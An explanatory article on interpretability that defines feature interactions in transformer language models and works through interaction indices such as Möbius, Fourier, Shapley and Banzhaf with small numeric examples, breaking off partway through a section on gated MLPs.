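# Feature interactions in large language models: how they arise and how they are detected

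## What is a feature interaction in a language model?

A feature interaction occurs in a large language model when two or more features have a joint effect on the model's output that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The features may be words in the prompt, examples in the training data, or parts of the model itself. A double negative is a simple example. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding interactions in long prompts, uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a sentiment classifier rates as positive. Blanking out "never" turns the rating negative. Scoring each word separately misses the combined effect of "never" and "fails".

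Researchers in interpretability, the study of why models produce the outputs they do, have mostly given one score to each word, training example or component. These scores are easy to read and take fairly little compute, but they go wrong when the output depends on combinations of words, examples or components.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the position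 of the current one. An MLP works on one position at a time and applies a nonlinear function to the information collected there.

Each block adds its result to a running total at each token's position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Gaperon, for example, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

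The effects of words on a language model's output need not add up, even though the final logits are a sum of the contributions of individual heads and MLPs. The contribution of a late head depends on what earlier blocks have written to the residual stream, so removing one part changes what other parts add.

### Units, ablations and value functions

To measure an effect, researchers remove something and observe how the output changes. The removal is called an ablation, and whatever they remove or keep is called a unit. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide the field into three literatures by the kind of unit studied and argue that all three use much the same techniques under different names.

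Input features are pieces of the prompt, and researchers usually ablate them by masking, which replaces the text with a neutral placeholder. The researcher chooses the size of each piece. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists sub-tokens, tokens, spans, sentences, whole documents and system prompts among the options. This choice affects which interactions an analysis can find. If each feature is a whole sentence, the analysis can't detect an interaction between two words inside it, because the sentence gets a single score.

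To ablate training examples, the researcher leaves some of them out, retrains the model on the rest, and looks at how the new model handles a test case. The simplest way to ablate an internal component, such as an attention head or a single neuron, is to set its output to zero during a run. Ferrando and colleagues also describe gentler methods, which replace the output with its average over many prompts or with its value on another prompt. All of these ablations can distort the measurement by putting the model in conditions that do not occur in ordinary use.

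The ablated model still has to yield a single number. The rule that gives this number for each set of units kept is the value function, written f(S) for a set S. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, use a different one for each kind of problem:

- For film reviews with some words masked, f(S) is the logit of the "positive" class.
- For answers to questions about a text, it is the perplexity of the answer that the model gave to the full prompt. Perplexity falls as the model assigns that answer a higher probability.
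- For training examples, it is the logit of the correct class on one test image minus the highest logit of any wrong class, after training on S alone. The model here was a small image classifier; the same experiment on a large language model would mean retraining it for every subset.
- For attention heads, it is the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice history questions with every head outside S set to zero.

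An interaction always depends on the choice of units, ablation and value function. For example, two words may interact strongly in their effect on the probability of one token but hardly at all in their effect on whether the finished answer is correct.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Her acting never fails to impress" a positive-sentiment score, and a researcher masks "never", "fails" or both while leaving the other four words in place. The scores in this example are invented.

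| Words kept | Score | Score if separate effects simply added |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | -1 | -1 |
| "fails" | -2 | -2 |
| both | +1 | -3 |

On its own "never" lowers the score by 1, and "fails" lowers it by 2. If the effects added, the two together would bring it to -3. The actual score is +1, which is 4 higher, and that gap is the interaction:

f(both) - f("never") - f("fails") + f(neither) = 1 - (-1) - (-2) + 0 = 4

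We add back the score with neither word because both single-word scores include it, so subtracting them removes it one time too many. In this example, that score is zero.

A marginal attribution gives each word a single score, and the several ways of computing that score disagree on this example. Adding each word alone to the masked sentence gives -1 for "never" and -2 for "fails". A reader would conclude from these scores that both words are criticism and that deleting either would make the review more favourable, but deleting "never" lowers the score from +1 to -2. Removing each word from the full sentence instead gives 3 for "never" and 2 for "fails", so both look like praise. Kang and colleagues report this second mistake in real marginal methods, which gave positive scores to both words in the same sentence.

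SHAP, probably the best-known marginal method, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a unit's effect over all the sets it could join. With two words, that is the average of the two answers above, so "never" gets (-1 + 3)/2 = 1 and "fails" gets (-2 + 2)/2 = 0. The scores now add up to the correct total of +1, but a reader would conclude that "fails" does nothing, although masking it takes the review from +1 to -1. Zhang and colleagues say that Shapley-based methods address the failure of one-at-a-time removal to capture synergy. In this example they do so only partly, because each word's score includes half of the interaction but mixes it with the word's own effect, and the two can't be separated using the final scores alone.

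Other marginal methods, such as LIME and the LASSO, have the same limit. They fit a linear formula, with one coefficient for each unit, to the outputs under many different masks. With the table's four rows weighted equally, the best such formula again gives "never" a coefficient of 1 and "fails" a coefficient of 0, and it accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the scores. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact.

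This problem is worst when the scores of individual tokens cancel. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) compares rankings of token pairs in eight of Google's Gemma 3 models against pairs that people had marked as belonging together. Its single-score baseline adds the two tokens' scores and takes the absolute value. A pair with scores of +2 and -2 therefore gets zero and ranks at the bottom, however strongly the two tokens interact.

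### Synergy, redundancy and order

An interaction is a synergy when it is positive, meaning that the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, and a redundancy when it is negative. Kang and colleagues found both in one photograph, which a model that takes images and text described as "A dog playing with a basketball." Together, patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball raised the score of that answer by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog interacted negatively, because once one part is visible, a second adds less. Repeated facts in a prompt can also be redundant. If two sentences both state the answer, masking either one may change nothing, in which case a test that removes one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero.

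The order of an interaction is the number of units in it, so "never" and "fails" form a second-order interaction. A third-order interaction is what remains of the joint effect of three units after subtracting their three separate effects and three pairwise interactions. Higher orders are defined the same way. Several competing formulas, known as interaction indices, quantify these higher-order interactions.

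Higher-order interactions occur in practice. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, the model wrongly chose false 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", the words that make the text resemble the standard puzzle. A later account, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The evidence covers one puzzle and one model, and a control that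 replaced four other words would strengthen the comparison, but these replacements test the model's behaviour directly and count against the single-word explanation.

The same case shows that the labels depend on the value function. The 2025 paper calls the four-word interaction negative, and the 2026 article calls it a synergy. The paper scored the correct answer, "true", and the four words together lowered that score. If it had scored the wrong answer instead, they would have raised the score. Reversing the sign of a value function turns every synergy into a redundancy, so interpreting either label requires knowing which output was scored.

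### Interaction and co-occurrence

Words that often appear together in text do not necessarily interact, because an interaction depends on how a model's output responds to them. For example, "film" and "director" appear together in many reviews, but a model's sentiment score for a review with both might still be the sum of what each word adds.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, distinguish interaction from dependence for prediction models in general. A function contains an interaction if it does not equal any sum of functions that each use one feature. Dependence is a statistical relation between the features themselves. In their example of predicting house prices, longitude and latitude interact, because each is of limited use alone but together they fix a location and are very informative. Nearness to the ocean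 is useful alone but depends on the coordinates, so it adds little once they are known.

Correlation and interaction between features can hide each other. König and colleagues compare two datasets. In the first, the features are independent and the outcome is X₁ + X₂. In the second, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the outcome is X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variation in the outcome and the two together explain all of it. The datasets look identical when judged by how well each set of features predicts the outcome, even though the second contains a strong interaction. This happens because the overlap between the features takes away exactly as much explained variation as the interaction adds.

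Ablating parts of a single prompt avoids this problem. Only the masks change, so the calculation doesn't use how often a word pair appears in ordinary writing, though that frequency may well have shaped what the model learned.

The distinction between interaction and co-occurrence also matters inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few internal features, directions that tend to stand for recognisable concepts. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, point out that a plain sum cannot distinguish "Starbucks" from a passage that mentions a star and some coffee. They added terms that multiply features together, then compared the learned weights of these terms with how often the features were active at the same time. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between features in an ordinary sparse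 autoencoder. The high figure is expected because covariance is itself close to a measure of joint activity. The low figure is more informative, but on its own it shows only that the weights do not copy frequency, which would also be true of random weights. Their steering experiments provide better evidence, since pushing a model's activations along the learned interaction directions moved its output towards the compound meaning.

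### Why testing every combination fails

Each unit is either kept or removed, so n units have 2ⁿ subsets. The six words of "Her acting never fails to impress" give 64 versions of the sentence, which a laptop can process in moments. Twenty words give 1,048,576. *ProxySPEX* (Butler et al.) uses question-answering prompts of 64 to 128 sentences, and the shortest has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masked versions.

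Testing only small sets reduces the number of model runs. The number of sets of d units grows roughly as n^d, far slower than 2ⁿ but still fast. A prompt of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At ten model runs a second, running the model once for each triple would take more than six months. Butler and colleagues put the practical limit of an existing general method for computing interaction scores at about 20 units. The counts are the same for training examples, but each run requires training the model in full.

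A search that scores words one at a time and tests combinations only among the high scorers can miss an interaction. In the invented review, the Shapley value of "fails" is zero, so this search would drop the word at the first step and never test the pair.

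## How is the strength of an interaction calculated?

An interaction index is a formula that turns a value function into a score for each set of units. Several indices are in use, and they can give very different scores. In a three-unit example below, the same pair scores 0, 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the index. Almost all indices start from the discrete derivative and differ mainly in how they average it.

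### The discrete derivative

Papers differ on whether a set lists the units a researcher keeps or the ones they mask. Here S is always the set of units kept. A lower-case letter gives the size of a set (s for S, t for T), and n is the total number of units.

The discrete derivative of one unit i is the change in the output when i joins a set of units T that are already visible:

Δ_i f(T) = f(T ∪ i) - f(T)

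The set T is the context. For a pair, we take the derivative twice, which measures how much the presence of i changes the effect of j:

Δ_ij f(T) = f(T ∪ ij) - f(T ∪ i) - f(T ∪ j) + f(T)

This is the calculation that gave 4 for "never" and "fails" in the invented review. For a set S of any size, it becomes an alternating sum over all subsets L of S:

Δ_S f(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (-1)^(s-l) f(T ∪ L)

The review had only two units, so the pair had only one context, the empty one. If all six words of the sentence were units, the pair would have 16 contexts, one for each subset of the other four words, and its derivative could differ in each. An index therefore needs a rule for combining contexts.

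### Möbius coefficients

The simplest rule uses only the empty context. The Möbius coefficient, also known as the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction, is

m(S) = Δ_S f(∅) = Σ_{L⊆S} (-1)^(s-l) f(L)

In the review, "never" has a coefficient of -1, "fails" has -2, and the pair has 4. Each coefficient measures an AND effect, which appears only when every unit in the set is present. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "sit down and take it easy", in which "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". Masking any one of those three words removes the effect.

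Adding the coefficients of all the subsets of S gives back f(S). For the full review, the sum is 0 - 1 - 2 + 4 = 1. Li and Zhang call a set of scores faithful if it reproduces the output for all 2ⁿ masked prompts in this way, and they cite a proof that the Möbius coefficients are the only AND scores that do so. But exact reconstruction is weak evidence about a model, because any list of 2ⁿ numbers, even a random one, has an exact Möbius expansion. The expansion becomes informative when a few coefficients account for most of the output.

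Measurements in the empty context may also have little to do with how words interact in the full text. For a review of 1,000 words, the coefficient for a pair comes from the model's responses to four versions of the text, none with more than two words visible.

### Fourier coefficients

A Fourier coefficient uses every masked prompt:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (-1)^(number of units in both S and T) f(S)

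An output counts positively if the prompt keeps an even number of the units in T and negatively if it keeps an odd number. This even-or-odd pattern is a parity, or XOR, function. The same sum, taken over the coefficients and without the factor 1/2ⁿ, recovers the outputs. The review's four scores (0, -1, -2 and +1) give:

- F(∅) = (0 - 1 - 2 + 1)/4 = -0.5
- F("never") = (0 + 1 - 2 - 1)/4 = -0.5
- F("fails") = (0 - 1 + 2 - 1)/4 = 0
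- F(both) = (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1

The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. The coefficient of a single unit is half its average effect, with the sign reversed. For example, keeping "never" raises the average score from -1 to 0, so its coefficient is -0.5.

The signs depend on each paper's convention, so it is worth checking. Kang and colleagues introduce S as the set of masked words, then switch to a mask in which 0 marks a masked word and 1 a kept one. Reading S as the masked set would reverse the sign of every odd-order Fourier coefficient and leave the even-order ones unchanged. Möbius coefficients could also change in size, because the calculation would start from the full sentence and remove words. The coefficient for "never" would go from -1 to -3, while "fails" would stay at -2 and the pair at 4.

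### Shapley and Banzhaf

The Banzhaf value, like the Shapley value, averages a single unit's derivative over all contexts. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write them as one formula with different weights:

- Shapley value: φ_i = Σ_T [t!(n-t-1)!/n!] Δ_i f(T)
- Banzhaf value: β_i = Σ_T [1/2^(n-1)] Δ_i f(T)

Both sums run over contexts that leave out i. The Shapley value gives each context size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value weights every context equally. In a 20-word prompt, the empty context gets 1/20 of the Shapley weight but only 1/524,288 of the Banzhaf weight. The Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on prompts with about half the words visible, because most contexts are about that size. With two units the weights are the same, so the Banzhaf values in the review are 1 and 0, like the Shapley values.

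The Shapley value is the only single-unit score that satisfies four axioms:

- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two units that have the same effect in every context receive the same score.
- Dummy: a unit that never changes the output receives zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with everything kept minus the output with everything masked.

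The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if we merge two units into one, the merged unit's value is the sum of the two original values. It generally does not satisfy efficiency.

The dummy axiom applies to the value function, which depends on how the researcher represents a missing unit, so the axiom alone does not guarantee a zero score for an input that the model ignores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) discusses two ways of averaging over missing inputs. The first fills them in without regard to the visible inputs, which guarantees a zero score for any input that the model ignores. The second fills them in with values that are likely given the visible inputs, so an ignored input can get a nonzero score if it carries information about one that the model uses.

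Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that the four axioms no longer determine a unique score once sets of units need scores too. The game theorists Grabisch and Roubens resolved this with a recursive axiom. It sets the score of a pair equal to the value of i when j is always present minus the value of i when j is always absent, and extends the same rule to larger sets. Starting from the two single-unit values, it leads to two indices:

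- Shapley interaction index: Σ_T [t!(n-s-t)!/(n-s+1)!] Δ_S f(T)
- Banzhaf interaction index: Σ_T [1/2^(n-s)] Δ_S f(T)

Here the contexts contain no units of S. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes a procedure that makes the Shapley weights easier to picture. It fuses the units of S into one artificial unit, puts all the units in random order, and computes the derivative of S with the units before the fused unit as the context. The Shapley interaction index is the average of this derivative over all orderings.

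Both indices are also weighted sums of the Möbius coefficients of every set that contains S, with smaller weights for sets that have more units outside S. The Shapley interaction index divides each coefficient by the number of these extra units plus one, and the Banzhaf interaction index halves it once for each extra unit. For a single word, the Shapley index therefore splits each coefficient equally among the words in its set, so "never" receives -1 + 4/2 = 1 and "fails" receives -2 + 4/2 = 0.

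Neither index is efficient, meaning that its scores don't always add up to the whole change in output. The Shapley values of the single units already add up to that change, so any nonzero total for the pairs and larger sets makes the overall sum differ from it.

### Three units, and a limit on the order

Readers often want scores only for single units and pairs, even though the model may use larger combinations. The Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf indices take a maximum order k for this purpose. They differ in how they treat interactions of more than k units.

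If an answer needs three separate facts and each fact is treated as a unit, the value function is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The Möbius coefficient is then 1 for the triple and 0 for every other subset. If only sets of up to k = 2 units can have scores, the triple's effect has to be assigned to smaller sets.

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep the Möbius coefficient for every set smaller than k. For sets of exactly k units, Shapley-Taylor averages over random orderings, with the context being the units that come before *all* the members of the set:

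(k/n) Σ_T Δ_S f(T) / C(n-1, t)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, a pair's derivative is 1 when the third unit is already present and 0 otherwise. Each ordering has one such pair, the last two units, so each pair scores 1/3. Each single unit scores 0, as the interaction distribution axiom requires. Under this axiom, when the value function is a pure AND of a set, the set's smaller subsets of order below k score 0. Shapley-Taylor is the only index that satisfies both this axiom and the four standard ones.

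Tsai and colleagues use regression to choose scores so that, for every S, the scores of its subsets up to order k add up as closely as possible to f(S). Faith-Shap weights the squared error for S by (n-1)/[C(n,s)·s·(n-s)] and requires an exact fit when all the units are kept and when none are. It is the only index defined by this kind of regression that satisfies all four standard axioms.

By symmetry, every unit in the example has the same score a and every pair has the same score b. Exact agreement on the full set requires 3a + 3b = 1. The prediction is a with one unit kept and 2a + b with two. The correct output is 0 in both cases, and the weights are equal, so we minimise a² + (2a + b)². The solution is a = -1/6 and b = 1/2. The negative score partly offsets the 1/2 that the formula would otherwise predict when only two units are present. It doesn't mean that a unit lowers the output,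 since no unit does so here.

Faith-Banzhaf gives every mask the same weight and drops the requirement of exact agreement. The resulting coefficients are 1/2 for each pair and -1/4 for each unit, with a constant term of 1/8.

| Index | Each unit | Each pair | The triple | Total, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 1/2 |
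| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | -1/6 | 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, k = 2 | -1/4 | 1/2 | none | 3/4 |

When the scores are used to predict the eight outputs, the total squared error is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/8 for Faith-Banzhaf. Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest error because it minimises exactly this quantity, while Faith-Shap minimises it under two constraints. Shapley-Taylor scores are easier to interpret here because single units, which do nothing alone, get zero. You cannot tell from any of the three sets of scores that the real interaction is a triple.

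The Banzhaf interaction index and Faith-Banzhaf agree on pairs because, as Tsai and colleagues show, the highest-order Faith-Banzhaf scores always equal the corresponding Banzhaf interactions. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) notes that the Banzhaf interaction index can also be defined through an approximation problem.

### Which index gives sensible answers?

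Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for Shapley-Taylor with a function that adds 1 for each of three units and a further c when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each unit 1 and each pair c/3, so the pairs share c exactly. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. One can restore efficiency by subtracting half of each pair's score from each member's Shapley value, but this leaves every unit with 1 - c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 - c/3, but those scores would not add up to the full output of 3 + c.)

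Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example, a majority vote of three, is less convincing. The output is 1 when at least two units are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 and the triple -2, which they consider a failure to find an obvious pairwise interaction. But a pair's derivative is +1 when the third unit is absent, because both votes are needed, and -1 when it is present, because either is enough. Zero is the correct average of the two. Faith-Shap with k = 2 also gives each pair 0, and it gives each unit 1/3. Its squared error over the eight masks is half that of Shapley-Taylor, which gives each pair 1/3. A zero score from any of these averages can therefore mean that strong interactions of opposite sign have cancelled out.

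Tsai and colleagues argue the opposite, using the example of a team of 11 people. A team of two or more produces 1 for each member, minus p for each pair of members, and smaller teams produce nothing. With p = 0.2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair -0.191, close to the 1 and -0.2 that define the function. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair zero, even though teams of intermediate size produce a good deal. Each person gets zero because a person alone produces nothing. The full team also produces 11 - 0.2 × 55 = 0, so the pair scores must sum to zero by efficiency and be equal by symmetry, which makes each of them zero. This is a serious weakness for language models, where a prompt can easily have the same score when complete and when fully masked.

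### AND-OR interactions

Redundant information is awkward to describe with AND effects. In the earlier example, two sentences both state the answer, and the output is 1 if either is visible. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for each sentence and -1 for the pair. With ten such sentences, all 1,023 non-empty sets have a coefficient of 1 or -1, even though the rule is still that the output is 1 if at least one sentence is visible.

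Li and Zhang add OR interactions for this purpose. An OR effect appears when at least one unit in the set is present. Their example is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. With N as the full set of units, the OR score of a non-empty set is

-Σ_{L⊆S} (-1)^(s-l) f(N without L)

The ten redundant sentences then need only a single OR score of 1. The OR scores for the invented review are 3, 2 and -4. The first two match the effect of removing each word from the full sentence, because an OR score is calculated starting from the complete prompt.

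Li and Zhang assume that real models combine AND and OR effects. They split the output into f_AND(S) = f(S)/2 + p(S) and f_OR(S) = f(S)/2 - p(S), then compute AND scores from the first part and OR scores from the second. They choose p to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the scores. They can also let each output deviate slightly, for instance by 5% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked prompt, which shortens the list of scores. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same split and treats only scores above a chosen threshold as salient.

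Any choice of p reproduces the outputs exactly, so the result depends on the preference for small scores, which doesn't always give a unique solution. For the invented review, one solution gives "fails" a score of -1, the AND of both words 3 and their OR -1. Another gives "never" +1, the AND 2 and the OR -2. In both, the absolute values add up to 5, the minimum possible, compared with 7 for AND scores alone. Solutions between these two also reach the minimum, so the strength of the AND interaction can be anything from 2 to 3 in an AND-OR explanation, whereas it is 4 as a Möbius coefficient.

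### Converting from Fourier coefficients

Researchers who have the Fourier coefficients can calculate every other index without running the model again. Let x_i be 1 if unit i is kept and 0 if it is masked. A parity function is a product of factors (1 - 2x_i), and multiplying them out gives a sum of AND functions, which produces the powers of -2 in the following formulas. Kang and colleagues derive most of these formulas, and Butler and colleagues add the one for OR scores.

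| Index for a set T | Formula |
|---|---|
| Möbius | (-2)^t × sum of F(S) over all S containing T |
| OR (T not empty) | -(-2)^t × sum of (-1)^s F(S) over all S containing T |
| Banzhaf interaction | (-2)^t × F(T) |
| Shapley interaction | (-2)^t × sum of F(S)/(s-t+1) over all S containing T with s-t even |
| Faith-Banzhaf | (-2)^t × sum of F(S) over all S containing T with s ≤ k |

With t = 1, the Banzhaf and Shapley rows give the single-unit values. For "never", both are -2 × (-0.5) = 1.

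The table in *ProxySPEX* gives the Banzhaf interaction as -2F(T) for sets of every size, but this formula is correct only for single units. For "never" and "fails", the formula would give -2 instead of (-2)² × 1 = 4, so a synergy would look like a redundancy. For a triple, it gives the right sign but a quarter of the correct magnitude.

For the other two indices it is simplest to calculate the Möbius coefficients first. Shapley-Taylor keeps them for sets smaller than k, and for a set of size k it adds up m(S)/C(s, k) over every S that contains it. Faith-Shap starts from m(T) and adds a correction for all the sets S that contain T and exceed the maximum order:

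(-1)^(k-t) · [t/(k+t)] · C(k,t) · Σ_S [C(s-1,k)/C(s+k-1,k+t)] m(S)

In the three-unit example, the correction is 1/2 for a pair and -1/6 for a single unit, the same scores as the regression gave.

Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, uses a different Fourier formula for SHAP, which divides each Fourier term by its order and adds up the terms of both odd and even order that involve a given feature. The two formulas are consistent because Morales expands the model over its possible *inputs*, while the formula in the table above expands the value function over *masks*. When the researcher averages over the missing inputs independently, Morales's terms for a given set of features add up to that set's Möbius coefficient, and dividing by the order shares that coefficient equally among the features, as described earlier.

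### Why noise affects the bases differently

Measured outputs contain errors. An accuracy computed from a small sample of questions varies by chance, and even when the output is deterministic, the many small interactions that a short explanation leaves out act much like noise. Suppose each f(S) has an independent error with standard deviation σ. A Möbius coefficient of order s adds and subtracts 2^s outputs without averaging them, so the standard deviation of its error is 2^(s/2)·σ, or 2σ for a pair and 32σ for a set of ten. A Fourier coefficient averages over all 2ⁿ outputs, so with ten units the standard deviation of its error is σ/32.

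Part of that gap comes from scale, because the Fourier coefficients of an AND effect are also small. The Banzhaf interaction index is a fairer comparison because it measures the same kind of derivative as the Möbius coefficient. For a pair among ten units, it averages the derivative over 256 contexts, which reduces the error from 2σ to σ/8. This advantage shrinks as the set grows, and for the set of all ten units there is only one context, so the index and the Möbius coefficient have the same error.

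Errors also affect the Möbius and Fourier coefficients differently. An error in the output for the fully masked prompt changes all 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients by its full size, but changes each Fourier coefficient by only 1/2ⁿ of that. If we keep every coefficient, these errors cancel when we reconstruct the other outputs. A short explanation keeps only a few coefficients, so the errors no longer cancel. The parity functions used in the Fourier transform are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks, so the average squared error of a prediction is the sum of the squared errors in the Fourier coefficients. The AND functions used in the Möbius transform overlap, because whenever a set is fully present all its subsets are too, so errors in their coefficients can reinforce each other.

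It is less clear how much the Möbius basis's amplification of noise matters in practice. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) describes a Möbius algorithm that tolerates noise when no interaction involves more than a fixed number of inputs. The later SPEX paper reports that the Möbius approach fails in practice because the basis amplifies noise, so it uses the Fourier basis instead. The two claims are compatible because the amplification is mild for pairs and triples, while a real model may have interactions among more inputs than the guarantee allows.

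## What makes features interact inside a transformer?

Much of a transformer's arithmetic is weighted sums, including the additions to the residual stream and the final conversion to logits. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a model built from these steps alone would have no interactions, however deep it was. In such a model, removing "never" would change the logits by the same amount whether or not "fails" was visible.

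Features interact through the transformer's few nonlinear operations. In attention, these are the product of queries and keys, the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, and the multiplication of those weights by values. Outside attention, they are the activation function in each MLP and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each block. A value function can add another if it converts logits to probabilities, which requires a softmax.

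### Attention multiplies pairs of features

At each position, an attention head computes a query from the residual stream and compares it with keys computed from the current and earlier positions. The score for two positions is the dot product of the query and the key. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rewrite this score in terms of internal features, a method they call QK (query-key) attribution. They use a sparse autoencoder to find the features at each position. If the query position has directions u_i with activations a_i, and the key position has directions v_j with activations b_j, then

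score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j)

The matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term multiplies one feature at the query position by one at the key position. The full sum also includes a constant bias on each side and the part of the stream that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. When a bias pairs with a feature, that feature has an effect that does not depend on any other feature.

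In an invented example, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The final token has an "Aunt" feature with activation 2, and "Sally" has a "name of an aunt" feature with activation 3. If the weight between them, u_iᵀ W v_j, is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. The query-side bias adds 1 whenever the "name of an aunt" feature is present, and one other token has a fixed score of 2. The head copies the identity of "Sally", which adds 5 times its attention weight on "Sally" to the logit for "Sally".

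| Features kept | Score | Attention weight | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "Aunt" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "name of an aunt" | 1 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| both | 4 | 0.88 | 4.40 |

The interaction between the two features is 3 in the score, 0.61 in the attention weight and 3.06 in the logit. The logit interaction also depends on a third feature, which identifies the name as "Sally". Without that feature, the head has nothing to copy and the last column is all zeros. The 3.06 is therefore a third-order interaction, which arises because the head multiplies the attention weight by the value.

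The softmax can make features interact even when their effects on the attention score add. Suppose a token has one rival and a score of 0, and two features of the token each add 2 to that score. If the rival's score is 4, the token's attention weight is 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. The two features together raise the weight by 0.28 more than the sum of their separate effects, which is a synergy. If the rival's score is 0, the weights are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, and the joint effect is 0.28 less than the sum, which is a redundancy. Attention weights also sum to 1, so a feature that increases attention to one token reduces attention to the others. Features of two distant tokens can therefore interact even if no query-key term contains both.

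### MLPs and normalisation

A ReLU unit, a simple kind of MLP neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If two features each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ - 1.5)

The unit outputs 0 when at most one feature is present and 0.5 when both are. It is an AND gate, and the pair has a Möbius coefficient of 0.5.

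The interaction depends on where the threshold lies. The unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) outputs 1, 2, 2 and 3 for the four combinations. Its input never drops below zero, so the features simply add. Inhibition produces a negative interaction. The unit max(0, x₁ - x₂) outputs 1 when only the first feature is present and 0 otherwise, so the pair has an interaction coefficient of -1.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out a limit on what one threshold can detect. Suppose a unit adds separate contributions from two numbers and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, because the combined input for each pair of sums is the same. The unit therefore can't respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no other pair. A model needs an intermediate step to do this, and in Claude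 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the researchers found features that respond to specific pairs of final digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

They tested these features on the sum 36+59. When they reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 to itself in the last digit would give 92. These results support the view that the model computes the last digit and the rough size of the answer in separate pathways, but the answer of 91 shows that this account of the last digit is incomplete.

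Many recent models use gated linear units (GLUs) in their MLPs. A GLU computes two sets of weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one set, and multiplies the two together. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, use an approximation from research on bilinear MLPs, which leave out the nonlinear function. The i-th output is then

Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk x_j x_k, with T_ijk = Σ_m D_im G_mj U_mk

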